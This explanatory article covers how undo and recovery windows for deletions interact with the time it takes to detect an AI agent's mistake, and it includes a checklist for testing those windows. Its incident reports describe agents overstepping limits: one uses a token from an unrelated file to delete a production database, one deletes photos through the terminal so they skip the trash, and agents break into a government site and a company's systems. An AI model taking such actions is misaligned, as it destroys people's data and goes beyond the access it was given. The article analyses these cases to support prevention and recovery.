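# Undo periods that end before an AI agent's mistake is noticed

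## How time-limited undo works and when it fails

Many software systems let people undo an action for a limited time. A deleted file stays in a trash folder for some weeks, an email program holds a message for a few seconds before sending it, and a shop accepts a cancellation until it starts to process the order. The period during which someone can still undo an action is the action's recovery window. When the window closes, the action becomes permanent without anyone having to do anything.

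AI agents now take some of these actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and tool use while it works on a task. Tools are the services through which the model acts, such as an email account, a calendar or a company's expense software. Given a pile of receipts to file, an agent plans a step, carries it out through a tool, checks the result and adjusts the plan, then repeats the process until it finishes or needs a person's answer. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy. Undo matters for agents because a model with access to the file system can delete a folder, not just recommend deleting it.

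Software postpones the final step of a deletion because many deletions are unwanted. People remove the wrong item, programs contain bugs, and hijackers who take over an account often delete the owner's data before using it for spam. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter by the company's reliability engineers, argues that deletion bugs can become so common that a limited period for undeleting is the main defence against permanent loss. But people who delete something usually want it gone, and Google (2020) gave that as a reason when it began automatically emptying the trash in Google Drive, its file storage service.

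### Four ways to postpone the final step

Deleting a file moves it to the trash, where it remains intact and still takes up storage, and its owner can restore it. After a set period (30 days in Google Drive), an automatic process permanently removes the file, a step called the purge. Emptying the trash by hand purges the file immediately, so the undo period can end well before its stated limit. Sharing can also delay the discovery of a mistaken deletion. Google's help page explains that when an owner trashes a shared file in Drive, other people can still open it until the purge. A colleague who opens the file from a link may therefore see no sign of trouble until the day it can no longer be restored.

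**Soft deletion beneath the application.** Soft deletion hides deleted data but keeps it restorable for a set time. It often happens in the storage service that an application runs on, where the user can't see it. When the application sends a delete request, the service marks the object as deleted and removes it from ordinary listings, but keeps its data. In Google Cloud's file storage, no one can read, change or overwrite a soft-deleted object. It can only be listed or restored, and restoring it creates a new live copy. The service permanently deletes the object when the retention period ends.

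A system can use both a trash folder and soft deletion. Google's engineers recommend soft-deleting whatever a user empties from the trash, so that support staff can still retrieve it. They treat the trash as the main defence against users' errors and soft deletion as the main defence against developers' errors. An agent can make either kind of error. It may press the same delete button as a user, or it may send a command straight to the storage system, as a developer's program would, in which case the file may never pass through the trash.

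When a Gmail user presses "Send", the service holds the message for five seconds by default and shows an "Undo" link. Clicking the link turns the message back into a draft; otherwise, the message goes out. Leggett (2009) announced the feature in *New in Labs* and warned that it cannot pull back an email that has already gone. Closing the browser during the pause does not stop the message. Levine (2023), in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*, describes how to lengthen the pause.

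**Buyers can cancel some orders until the seller processes them.** The shop holds the order with a cancel button beside it, which may disappear once the order enters the shipping process. Amazon's cancellation window ends at that point rather than after a fixed number of minutes. Other sellers publish a time limit. iFixit's *How do I cancel my order?* gives buyers of its repair parts and tools 25 minutes, and shipping begins right afterwards.

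A buyer who misses the cancellation period can still refuse the parcel or send it back. This is compensation, a later action that offsets an effect without removing it, as a refund or a correction does. Returning a delivered order takes time and postage, and may cause someone to miss a deadline. Cancelling the order while it was still waiting would have been restoration, which returns the affected thing to its earlier state.

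When a system holds a message or an order before sending it, undoing it only means cancelling it. Deletion takes effect at once, and undoing it depends on what the system has saved. Even if a deleted folder can be restored from the trash, people may need it before then, for example in a meeting.

### Why a backup or an audit log is something else

A backup is a separate copy, usually made on a schedule, that an operator can load back into the application. It contains only what existed when the copy was made, so a file that someone creates on Tuesday morning and an agent deletes that afternoon will be in the trash but not in any nightly backup. An old backup may still contain a file that the trash purged months ago, if the operator kept the backup that long.

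Restoring a backup can also do damage. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested recovery on small text files that a second writer had changed after the agent's edit. Restoring the saved snapshot brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work. A backup also can't undo a sent message or a placed order. It can restore the sender's copy of an email, but the recipient has still read it.

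An audit log lists who did what and when. It may show the minute an agent's account deleted a folder but contain none of the files. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration: a complete record of the prior state, the existing authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. Some logs store the old values in full and so may meet the first requirement, but that doesn't ensure the other two. Logs do help people find a mistake sooner, provided somebody reads them.

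### The condition for recovery

Picture a line that starts at the mistaken action. Further along, someone recognises the mistake. Further still, someone finishes restoring the data. Expiry, the moment at which undo stops working, can fall anywhere on the line after the action, and everything depends on whether it falls before or after the restoration. Three durations describe the picture:

- Detection time (D) runs from the mistaken action until a person or a monitor recognises it as a mistake.
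- Response time (R) runs from that recognition until someone has restored the data or stopped its expiry.
- The effective window (W) is the recovery window that applies to this action, taken by this route, under the current settings.

Recovery is possible when

D + R ≤ W

The effective window can differ from the nominal window, which is the period stated in a product's documentation or interface. For example, the trash's 30-day window doesn't apply to a file that an agent deletes with a command that bypasses the trash.

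Detection ends when someone recognizes the mistake, which can be some time after the first symptom. An owner who notices a missing folder but assumes a colleague moved it has not yet detected the mistake. Response also takes longer than people tend to allow for, because someone has to find out who has permission to restore, pick out the right items and run the job. Google's *Delete or restore a shared drive and its files for your users* warns administrators that a large restore might take some time, and that starting one restore while another is running cancels one of them.

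Suppose an owner recognises a mistake on day 28 of a 30-day window and needs three days to restore the files. The restoration would finish on day 31, but the files would already have been purged. An expiry hold can prevent this by stopping deleted data from being purged while people examine a suspected mistake. If the owner can place a hold on day 29, they need only one day of the window to respond, instead of three, and the restoration can take as long as necessary.

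The security writer Winn Schwartau uses an older version of the same inequality in his time-based security. A defence works if P > D + R, where P is how long the protection holds, D is the time it takes to detect an attack, and R is the time it takes to respond. In his example, a jeweller's window breaks at once, so P is zero, while the alarm and police car together take 121 seconds. The jeweller can increase P by fitting stronger glass, and the equivalent for undo is a longer undo period.

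For a series of mistakes, the useful measure is coverage, the share for which detection time (D) plus response time (R) fits within the effective window. Take ten invented mistakes for which D + R is 1, 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 15, 28, 75 and 311 days. A 30-day window covers eight of them, or 80 percent, and a 60-day window covers the same eight. The typical mistake in this list takes about a week to detect and respond to, but the owner of the files in the 311-day case could not use either window to recover them. Coverage also counts every mistake equally, whether it deleted a duplicate photo or a year of accounts.

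A gradual error repeatedly does small amounts of damage over days or months, so each damaged item has its own expiry date. If an agent wrongly deletes three invoices every night and the owner notices after 60 nights, a 30-day trash still holds about 90 of the 180 invoices, and the other 90 are past recovery. Stopping the agent prevents new deletions, but three more invoices expire each day while the owner investigates, unless someone restores them or places an expiry hold first.

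### The folder of tax records

In a hypothetical case, a small firm asks an agent to tidy its shared drive. On 5 March the agent mistakes a folder of tax records for leftover drafts and deletes it. The trash keeps items for 30 days, so until 4 April anyone with access can restore the folder in about a minute, but nobody has a reason to look. On 4 April the system purges it. On 10 January the following year, the owner starts preparing the tax return and looks for the folder.

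Detection time was 311 days and the undo window was 30, so the deletion was already permanent when the owner noticed it, and even an instant response would have been too late. A reviewer who assessed the agent in March and marked "delete file" as a reversible action would have described the system accurately, because the deletion could be undone when the agent made it. But the label didn't cover when the owner would next need the folder.

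Administrators can often retrieve files for a while after the trash has purged them. Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users* puts the limit at 25 days. In the example, this would extend the window to 29 April, still more than eight months before the owner notices the loss in January. If the firm kept an audit log, the owner could use it to find out exactly when the folder disappeared, but not to recover it.

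### Why delegation can lengthen detection

A person who deletes the wrong file has a fair chance of realising within seconds, because they chose the file and saw it disappear. Leggett relied on this when building Gmail's pause, on the theory that five seconds would be enough to catch most regrettable emails. The theory holds only if the sender is looking at the screen and knows what they meant to send.

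The owner of a file that an agent deleted may not notice the mistake when it happens. The drive is tidy, as they asked, and the deletion was one step among dozens. The agent's closing message may have described the job without listing every file. Even if the agent asked for approval along the way, users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, as Anthropic acknowledges. So the owner's first chance to notice may be the next time they need the file, which for tax records is about once a year. The file may also belong to someone other than the person who gave the instruction. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that an operator can have a complete technical trace of an agent's action while the person it affected has not been notified.

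This argument is based on how delegated work is arranged, not on measured detection times. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public papers and documents and found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37 of them and recovery in only 2, but they studied what developers publish and had no data from users. The gap also existed before AI, since the owner of a shared drive is just as unaware when a colleague clears it out, but agents make it easier to delegate more of this work and watch less of it.

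Delegating a task to an agent need not delay the discovery of a mistake, because the agent can report it. In early 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to organise his wife's desktop. By his account, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records as an allegation, it deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photos. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, the agent deleted the folder through the terminal, where users type commands directly, and so bypassed the trash. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which the agent told Davidov that it had made a mistake and named the directory it had removed. Apple's support staff then pointed him to an iCloud feature that keeps removed files for 30 days, and he recovered the photos. If the agent had reported only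 that the desktop was tidy, the 30 days could have run out before anyone noticed the photos were missing.

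## Finding the recovery window that really applies

Davidov's photos could not be recovered from the computer's trash, but they could be recovered from iCloud for 30 days. The stated recovery window usually applies when a person clicks a delete button. An agent may reach the same file or database another way, and the recovery window can then be shorter or absent.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its customers depended on a live production database, which PocketOS kept on a virtual disk, called a volume, at the hosting company Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that volume.

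The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. It took an access token, which works like a password for programs, from a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says Railway never warned him that it could also delete volumes. The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send it commands. Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

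The backups disappeared with the volume, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, then spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while drivers were arriving to collect cars. When he asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed only staging would be affected. Models can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, so the reply is weak evidence about the cause.

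Abdelwahab gave Railway's side the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirmed that the API deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo it, while the web dashboard delayed the same deletion by 48 hours.

The accounts differ on two other points. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens limited to one workspace or project, and says PocketOS's token covered the whole account, though he accepts that Railway's setup process made this the easy choice. Crane also believed the deletion had destroyed the backups, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable. He adds that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for emergencies such as hardware failure, even for customers who never set up their own.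 Railway's statements suggest that PocketOS's data came from the disaster backups, but don't completely rule out the customer's own backups.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "legacy endpoint" that lacked the delay, in a statement quoted in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). But ten days before the incident, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still gave the command as an ordinary example, with a warning that it would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". Railway had therefore published both windows: 48 hours in its volume documentation and none in its API documentation. A customer who had read only the volume documentation would have had the wrong figure for an agent using the API.

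Crane noticed the mistake quickly and says he alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes. The data came back on Sunday. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the whole recovery took two days. Cooper says the restoration took half an hour once he and Crane were in contact, so most of the response time went on reaching someone who could help.

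If the agent had deleted the volume through the dashboard, Crane could have cancelled the deletion himself with nearly all of the 48 hours left. The effective window for deletions through the API was zero, so even a ten-minute detection time failed the condition D + R ≤ W, and extending the dashboard's window to a month would have made no difference.

Published dates for the incident vary. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* gives 25 April, but Crane posted on that day, a Saturday, that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", which would be 24 April. The AI Incident Database also lists 24 April.

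Railway then announced in *Changelog #0288* that volume deletions through the API would now wait 48 hours, as dashboard deletions already did. PocketOS's data had come back "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Another Railway customer had made the same mistake eleven days earlier, with a worse result. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes two volumes competing for the same place in a database service. On 13 April, the customer deleted the wrong one through the API, and it held the production data. The post doesn't mention an agent. The customer asked for any snapshot from before 20:40 that evening. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API are immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to the dashboard.

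The employee offered no disaster backup, but he was answering a duplicate of the thread, so the customer may have heard more elsewhere. Crane's post had drawn more than 6.8 million views by Leib's count, and nobody outside Railway can tell whether that affected the outcome. An owner planning ahead can't count on a copy the provider keeps for its own emergencies, so the correct recovery window to list for this command before the change was zero.

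### Listing the window for each command

An owner can find such gaps in advance by listing every delete or overwrite command that the agent could run. The list should be based on what the agent's credentials permit, because its job description may be much narrower. PocketOS's token was meant for managing domains, so a list based on that purpose would have omitted database deletion. The list should also include commands permitted by any tokens in files the agent can read.

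Each command then needs an answer to five questions.

1. Which route does the command take? A web page, an API and a terminal command can each have a different window for the same item. Some providers treat them alike. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* (2026) describes a 30-day trash that covers deletions from the company's dashboard, API and command-line tool. In Akamai's cloud service, by contrast, nobody can undo the deletion of a volume, according to Akamai's *Delete a volume*. If an agent can reach an item by several routes, the owner should plan with the shortest window among them.

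2. When does the clock start? With soft deletion it normally starts at the moment of deletion, under the setting in force at that moment. Google Cloud gives the example of a storage bucket, a container for files, with a seven-day period. Someone deletes one file, raises the period to ten days and deletes another. The first file still expires after seven days. Lengthening the period after a mistake therefore does nothing for the data already deleted, and it can't serve as an expiry hold.

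3. Who can restore the item, and by what steps? The person who notices the loss may lack the permission. In Fabric, Microsoft's platform for storing and analysing company data, people with the "viewer" role in a workspace can't recover a deleted item, while contributors, members and administrators can. The list should name a person and a substitute.

4. What can end the window early? The usual causes are a manual purge, a changed setting or plan, and the deletion of whatever contains the item.

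5. Would the backups survive the same command? According to Railway's *Backups*, wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and a customer can restore a backup only into the same project. Fabric has a similar trap. Deleting a data warehouse there also deletes its snapshots, and recovering the warehouse does not bring them back.

The retention period for a surviving backup starts when the backup runs, so some of it may have passed before the agent makes its mistake. If the service keeps each backup for *K* days and the last good one was *a* days old at the time of the mistake, the owner has *K* − *a* days left to use it. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If the mistake comes just before the next backup is due, those periods leave about 5, 20 and 59 days. The backup also lacks the last *a* days of work before the mistake. In the monthly case,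 the owner could still restore the database 59 days after the mistake, but only to its state about 30 days before the mistake.

Point-in-time recovery reduces that loss. The database service saves a full copy at intervals and records every change in between, so an operator can replay the changes up to the minute before the mistake. For Postgres, a widely used database program, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a window of "roughly 4 weeks", because the service keeps the last four weekly full copies. Just after a new copy is complete, the oldest of the four is 21 days old, so 21 days is the safer figure for planning. The customer has to switch the feature on, and the window begins with the first full copy after that, so switching it on after a mistake doesn't let the customer restore the database to its state before the mistake.

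### Published periods in 2026

These are default periods. An organisation may have changed its own, so they show where to start looking.

| What the agent deletes | Default window | What changes it | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| File or bucket in Google Cloud Storage | 7 days | Adjustable from 7 to 90 days; 0 switches it off | August 2026, Google Cloud |
| File in Google Drive | 30 days in the trash | Emptying the trash ends it; administrators then have up to 25 days | Google; automatic emptying began in 2020 |
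| Shared workspace in Microsoft Fabric | 7 days | Adjustable from 7 to 90 days | April 2026, Microsoft |
| Personal workspace in Fabric | 30 days | Fixed | April 2026, Microsoft |
| Single item in a Fabric workspace | None | 7 to 90 days once an administrator turns recovery on, for supported types only | April 2026, Microsoft |
| Volume on Railway | 48 hours | No window through the API before late April 2026 | 2026, Railway |
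| Data inside a Postgres database on Railway | None until the customer enables point-in-time recovery, then about 4 weeks | Deleting the volume or project ends it | 2026, Railway |
| Project on Roboflow | 30 days | Emptying the trash ends it | May 2026, Roboflow |
| Volume on Akamai | None | Nothing | Undated, Akamai |

An agent that handles office work also needs rows for Gmail, OneDrive and SharePoint. The owner should take the recovery periods from each provider's current help pages and check them against the organisation's own retention settings.

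Smaller deletions can be harder to undo by default. In Microsoft Fabric, if an agent deletes a whole shared workspace, the workspace can be restored for seven days, and administrators can't turn that protection off. If the agent deletes one notebook inside the workspace, the notebook can't be restored unless an administrator has turned on item recovery. Microsoft keeps an item's underlying data for a further seven days after a permanent deletion, so the data may be recoverable, but not the item as it was.

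Even a figure from the provider's own documentation can be imprecise or out of date. Railway's Postgres guide says weekly backups are kept for one month, but its backups page says 27 days. The guide also says that restoring an older backup removes newer ones, while the backups page says they stay on the old volume. Railway also kept its warning that wiping a volume deletes all backups, although Abdelwahab had written that the company now delays the deletion of backups too. Where two official pages conflict, the owner should enter the worse answer until a test shows which is correct.

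### What closes a window early

An agent cleaning up to save space has a reason to empty the trash. Doing so can cause more damage than the deletions that filled it, so it needs its own row in the list and probably its own approval rule. In Fabric, only a workspace's administrators can permanently delete an item that is still recoverable, so an agent with a contributor's role could delete an item but not purge it.

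Overwriting data may not open a recovery window at all. If an agent saves a blank spreadsheet over a full one, nothing goes to the trash because nothing was deleted. The old contents survive only if the service stores earlier versions. Google Cloud's soft deletion also covers overwritten files. Railway's 48-hour window covers only the deletion of a whole volume, so it doesn't apply if an agent runs a command that sets every customer's address to the same street. The owner would then need point-in-time recovery or an earlier backup.

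Administrators can also shorten a window for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as cost. When Google introduced soft deletion for its cloud storage, it enabled the feature on existing buckets as well as new ones. Customers pay to store the deleted files, and the bill can rise sharply where programs create and delete many short-lived files. In *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale*, Noer and Roth (2024) show customers how to find the buckets where the feature costs most and disable it there. They also include a command that turns it off across an entire organisation. This is reasonable advice for temporary files, but it means one bucket can have a seven-day window while another in the same company has none. The owner therefore has to check the setting on each bucket the agent can reach.

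A lapsed subscription can lead to data being deleted without anyone issuing a delete command. Under Railway's *Pricing Plans*, the company deletes a customer's volumes 30 days after a free or trial plan expires, 60 days after the customer cancels a Hobby plan and 90 days after they cancel a Pro plan. In *Postgres and Redis volumes deleted from an active project*, santiago-restrepo (2026) describes returning in August to a project that had sat idle since about February. The services were still there, but both volumes were gone. According to Railway's automated reply, the subscription had lapsed sometime after May and Railway had removed the volumes before the customer resubscribed. The plan allowed no backups, and the Postgres volume had held the only copy of the database.

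The most damaging way to lose a recovery window early is to delete the container that holds the data. Google Cloud customers who delete a project can't use soft deletion to restore the buckets inside it, whatever period they had set. Railway's guide warns that when a customer deletes a project or volume, only copies stored outside the project survive for good, and it recommends a scheduled job that exports the database to separate storage. An agent with permission to delete a whole project can bypass every recovery window inside it, so the owner should list the largest container the agent can delete as well as the files.

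### An open window that nobody can use

*Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (Anonymous, 2026) describes how a team lost a development database in July 2026 while the recovery window was still open. The team had accidentally deleted the database's volume, and Railway's command-line tool showed exactly when it would expire. They tried to attach the volume to a running service to read its files. The tool reported success, but every attempt to open the volume failed. Railway's automated reply explained that a soft-deleted volume is frozen. The way to restore it was through a link that Railway had emailed to the workspace's administrators when the volume was deleted. By the time that reply came, the team had given up on the data.

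A restoration link in an email is easy to miss. In *My claude code deleted the whole project, is it possible to recover* (thwu1, April 2026), a Railway customer reported that an agent had deleted a project half an hour earlier. Other users told the customer to look for a restoration email, but the customer couldn't find one. No Railway employee answered in the thread, and nothing in it confirms what happened. If the report is accurate, the customer noticed the deletion within 30 minutes, but noticing it that early didn't help.

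The confirmation a program receives may not reveal the recovery window. After Railway changed its API, meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, ran the delete command several times on the same volume. The service confirmed the deletion each time, but the volume stayed in the list. It was still in its 48-hour recovery window, which the confirmation didn't mention. The dashboard didn't help, because it shows each volume beside the service that uses it, and this volume no longer had one. An agent would receive the same confirmation and could report the volume as permanently gone when someone could still restore it, or conclude that the deletion had failed and try something more drastic.

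When an administrator has turned on item recovery, Fabric sends its "delete succeeded" event at the permanent deletion, not the soft deletion. An owner who relies on that event to catch an agent's mistakes would be alerted only after the recovery window had closed.

### A 48-hour window over a weekend

A 48-hour window can be too short even when the route is right and the link is in the right inbox. gcerdas16 (2026) deleted the project behind a client's online shop sometime between Thursday 7 May and Sunday 10 May, and asked for help in *Need to restore a deleted project with production data* after the window had passed. A Railway employee checked, found the project's resources gone and said that the company kept no snapshots beyond the 48 hours.

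Recovery windows run on calendar time, but people often notice mistakes only during working hours. Suppose deleted volumes can be recovered for two days, and an agent deletes one at 16:30 on a Friday in an office that works from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays. The window closes at 16:30 on Sunday, and only 30 minutes of it fall within working hours. The first person back arrives at 9:00 on Monday, 16 and a half hours after the window closed.

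With a 48-hour window, an item is still recoverable at 9:00 on Monday only if the agent deleted it after 9:00 on Saturday, or after 10:00 if restoring takes an hour. Everything the agent deletes on Friday night, when a long clean-up job might well run unattended, will expire before anyone returns. If Monday is a public holiday, the gap between a Friday-afternoon deletion and the return of staff grows to 88.5 hours. Running the clean-up job at 9:00 on Monday instead puts 16 of the 48 hours in working time.

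PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon. If the agent had deleted it through the dashboard and Crane had noticed nothing that day, the rental firms would have found their bookings missing on Saturday morning, with more than 24 hours left to cancel the deletion. A business that closes at weekends would not get that warning. For a window this short, the list should show both its length and the day and hour it would close, counting from when the agent usually runs.

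### Testing the listed window

According to Railway's guide, "A backup you have never restored is unverified." The same is true of a recovery window. You can test one by deleting something unimportant the way the agent would and then restoring it.

1. Create two test items in a non-production project with the same settings and plan as the real one. Put recognisable data in both. Railway's reply to meirelon described the 48-hour hold as applying to volumes that still contain data, so an empty volume might give a false result.
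2. Have the agent delete both items, using its normal credentials and its normal route. A person clicking "delete" in the dashboard tests something else, and would have found a reassuring 48 hours at PocketOS.
3. Restore the first item straight away. The person who would handle a real incident should do this, without help from whoever designed the test. This shows whether the route has a window at all and whether that person has the permission, the link and the instructions.
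4. Restore the second item shortly before the listed window closes. A quick restoration shows only that some window exists, and this later one shows that it lasts as long as the list claims. For a 48-hour window that opens on Friday afternoon, the attempt falls on Sunday. If nobody is willing to come in for the test, the owner has learned something about the real case.
5. Open what came back and compare it with the original, including who has access to it.

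The last step matters because a restored item can look complete when it isn't. In Google Cloud, restoring a bucket with the command-line tool brings back an empty bucket, and the files must be restored separately. Fabric restores an item without its sharing permissions, so colleagues may still lack access. If a team keeps its Fabric definitions in Git, a system for tracking changes to code, a routine sync may also re-create a deleted item under its old name but without its data, and someone who checks only the name would wrongly report a successful recovery.

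Databases need a fuller drill. Railway's guide recommends restoring a copy into a scratch database, comparing each table's row count with production and spot-checking recent rows in the most important tables. The operator then records how long the restoration took and how old the copy was. The restoration time is part of the response time (R). A full database may take hours to restore, compared with seconds for a tiny test file, so at least one test should use data of realistic size. Subtracting R from the window gives the latest point at which someone can notice a mistake and still have time to undo it. If restoring takes three hours, a 48-hour window leaves at most 45 hours for detection.

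A test result applies only to the route and settings used in the test. The owner should repeat the test whenever the plan, retention setting or credentials change, or the provider changes its interface, as Railway did within days of the PocketOS deletion. An entry in the list might read: "We deleted a volume through the API with the agent's own token. The listed window is 48 hours. After 46 hours, the workspace administrator restored the volume in 20 minutes using the emailed link. We checked its contents and access. We have not tested deleting the project, so we treat it as permanent."

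## Estimating how long a mistake goes unnoticed

Testing a recovery window shows an owner how long people have to notice a mistake. Providers publish these windows, but they can't say how long a particular firm will take to notice that a particular folder is missing. The owner has to estimate that from past incidents, how often people use the data, and the firm's own records.

The best-measured cases come from Facebook and Google. The dated ones run from 2012 to 2019, and people and ordinary software made the mistakes, not AI agents. The cases are still a fair guide to deletions that nobody saw, because a missing file looks the same to its owner whether a script or an agent removed it.

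### Deletion bugs at Facebook and Google

In July 2018, Facebook's developers investigated users' complaints and discovered a bug that had wrongly deleted hundreds of millions of videos. The bug had entered the code 100 days earlier. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) explains that a temporary item and a permanent item could point to the same video. When the temporary item expired, the software deleted the video too, although the permanent item still needed it. Ordinary use of the site triggered the bug.

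Recovery took 70 days and more than ten engineering teams. Facebook stored each video as many separate pieces in two storage systems, each with its own backups, and the engineers had no accessible record of which deleted pieces belonged together. They had to search one system's backups to find out what to fetch from the other. They couldn't recover everything, because the bug had run for longer than Facebook kept the backups.

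DELF is the system Facebook built to make deletion safer, and it keeps a temporary copy of whatever it deletes. Between February and December 2019, engineers used those copies to recover wrongly deleted data in 21 incidents. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues describe a few incidents from that period in detail:

- In April, a developer ran a clean-up job to remove invalid records of users' devices. A bug in the job deleted about 100 million records, many of them valid, and made it harder for people to log in. Automatic alerts exposed the mistake the same day, and two engineers restored the records in 12 hours.
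- In October, a change to Instagram meant that people who shared a photo could delete the original by deleting their own discussion of it. About 17,000 photos disappeared, including some with tens of millions of likes and comments. Users' reports brought the problem to light within 10 days, and the restoration took about 10 more.
- Another bug deleted the wrong videos for two years before users' reports exposed it. By then the temporary copies of the early deletions had long expired. This was the only incident of the period with significant data loss.

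These detection times are too few to give a typical figure for the 21 incidents, but their range is informative. Within one company, in under a year, they ranged from less than a day to two years, and the slowest case caused the serious loss. People needed the device records every time they logged in, and millions had seen the popular photos, but an old video may have no regular viewers, so a mistake affecting it can go unnoticed for longer.

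Google found a similar pattern in a study of 19 of its own data recovery efforts. The hardest cases involved small-scale deletion or corruption that staff discovered weeks to months after the faulty software was released. Google's engineers contrast a database that shrinks from a million rows to ten within a minute with one that loses ten rows a minute for weeks. The second database loses 14,400 rows a day, or about 300,000 in three weeks, without ever looking suddenly empty.

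The dates of one incident at Google Music, a service that stored and played people's music collections, are precise enough to measure how long the mistake went unnoticed. On 6 February 2012, the team first ran a redesigned program for removing tracks that users had deleted. The program also removed references to tracks that users had kept. The team saw nothing wrong, so it let the next stage of the program delete the audio. On 6 March, a user reported that tracks which used to play were being skipped, and staff looked into a possible streaming fault. The next day, an engineer found that a reference was missing and traced the loss to the deletion program. On 8 March, a count showed that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 references, affecting 21,000 users.

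The complaint came on day 29, he recognized the mistake on day 30, and the count came on day 31, so the detection time was 30 days. If the trash had kept tracks for 30 days, those deleted on the first day would have expired while he was working out what had happened.

The first run alone removed hundreds of thousands of tracks, so some listeners had almost certainly tried to play one within days. Most of the month's delay probably arose because listeners who came across the fault didn't report it, or mistook a skipped song for a temporary glitch. An owner who considers only when somebody will next open a file will therefore underestimate how long a mistake goes unnoticed.

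### How much a slow fault has already destroyed

Facebook's video bug was a gradual error. When developers discovered it, the first video had been missing for 100 days and the latest for less than one. To see how this affects recovery, suppose the bug deleted the same number of videos every day until it stopped on day 100, and each video could be recovered for 90 days after its deletion.

On day 100, the copies from the first 10 days have already expired, so 10 percent of the videos are beyond recovery. If copies go on expiring during the 70-day recovery and the engineers secure them only at the end, everything deleted before day 80 has expired by day 170. The loss is then 80 percent. In general, when *D* runs from the fault's first deletion and *R* from its discovery until someone secures the copies,

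share lost = (D + R − W) / D

A negative result means that nothing is lost, and a result above 1 means that everything is.

Cohn-Gordon and colleagues don't report either percentage. They give 90 days as Facebook's general limit for backups, but that limit may not have applied to both storage systems in 2018, and the bug probably didn't delete exactly the same number of videos every day. The calculation shows how much could depend on the response to a late discovery.

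The loss can also depend on the order in which engineers restore the data. Suppose they work at a steady pace that would restore all the surviving videos in 70 days. If they begin with the oldest copies, the loss stays at 10 percent, because they restore 90 days' worth of deletions in 70 days and so stay ahead of expiry. If they begin with the newest, the oldest copies expire before engineers reach them, and about 49 percent of the videos are lost. If they placed an expiry hold on day 100, the order wouldn't matter.

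Under the same assumptions, the result is much worse for the two-year bug. By day 730, the copies of videos deleted in the first 640 days would have expired, so 88 percent of the wrongly deleted videos would be gone when the bug was discovered. An immediate hold could save only the remaining 12 percent.

### What agents did in 2026, and when people found out

In several incidents in 2026, AI developers learned late that their own agents had broken into systems or uploaded files without permission. The agents are not known to have deleted anything, so the dates show how long an agent's actions can go unexamined but don't tell us how long a deletion would go unnoticed.

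On 18 June 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, an agent asked to research spending on medicines broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website with figures on the public health insurance scheme. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the breach to 19 June local time and OpenAI's own record of it to 12 August or earlier. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

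According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI began that review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The review was not regularly scheduled, so without that attack the June intrusion could have stayed hidden for longer.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts from the first access. Those 84 days include up to 55 before OpenAI detected the intrusion and at least 29 between detection and disclosure. The email waited almost 36 hours in a public inbox that, according to a minister, staff checked once a day. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

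The distinction matters when the party that detects a mistake can't undo it. Suppose the agent had deleted the agency's files and the agency had 60 days to restore them. OpenAI would have known about five days before the deadline, but the agency would have received the email 24 days after it. The response time should include disclosure, because the agency can't start restoring files until it learns of the deletion. An owner whose agent works on a client's or supplier's systems should allow time to find the right contact and get an answer.

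Learning the extent of the damage can take longer than noticing the mistake. In its September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had deleted data or accessed credentials. According to IT-Online, its later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An early finding that nothing was deleted may also need correcting, so it's a poor reason to let deleted data expire.

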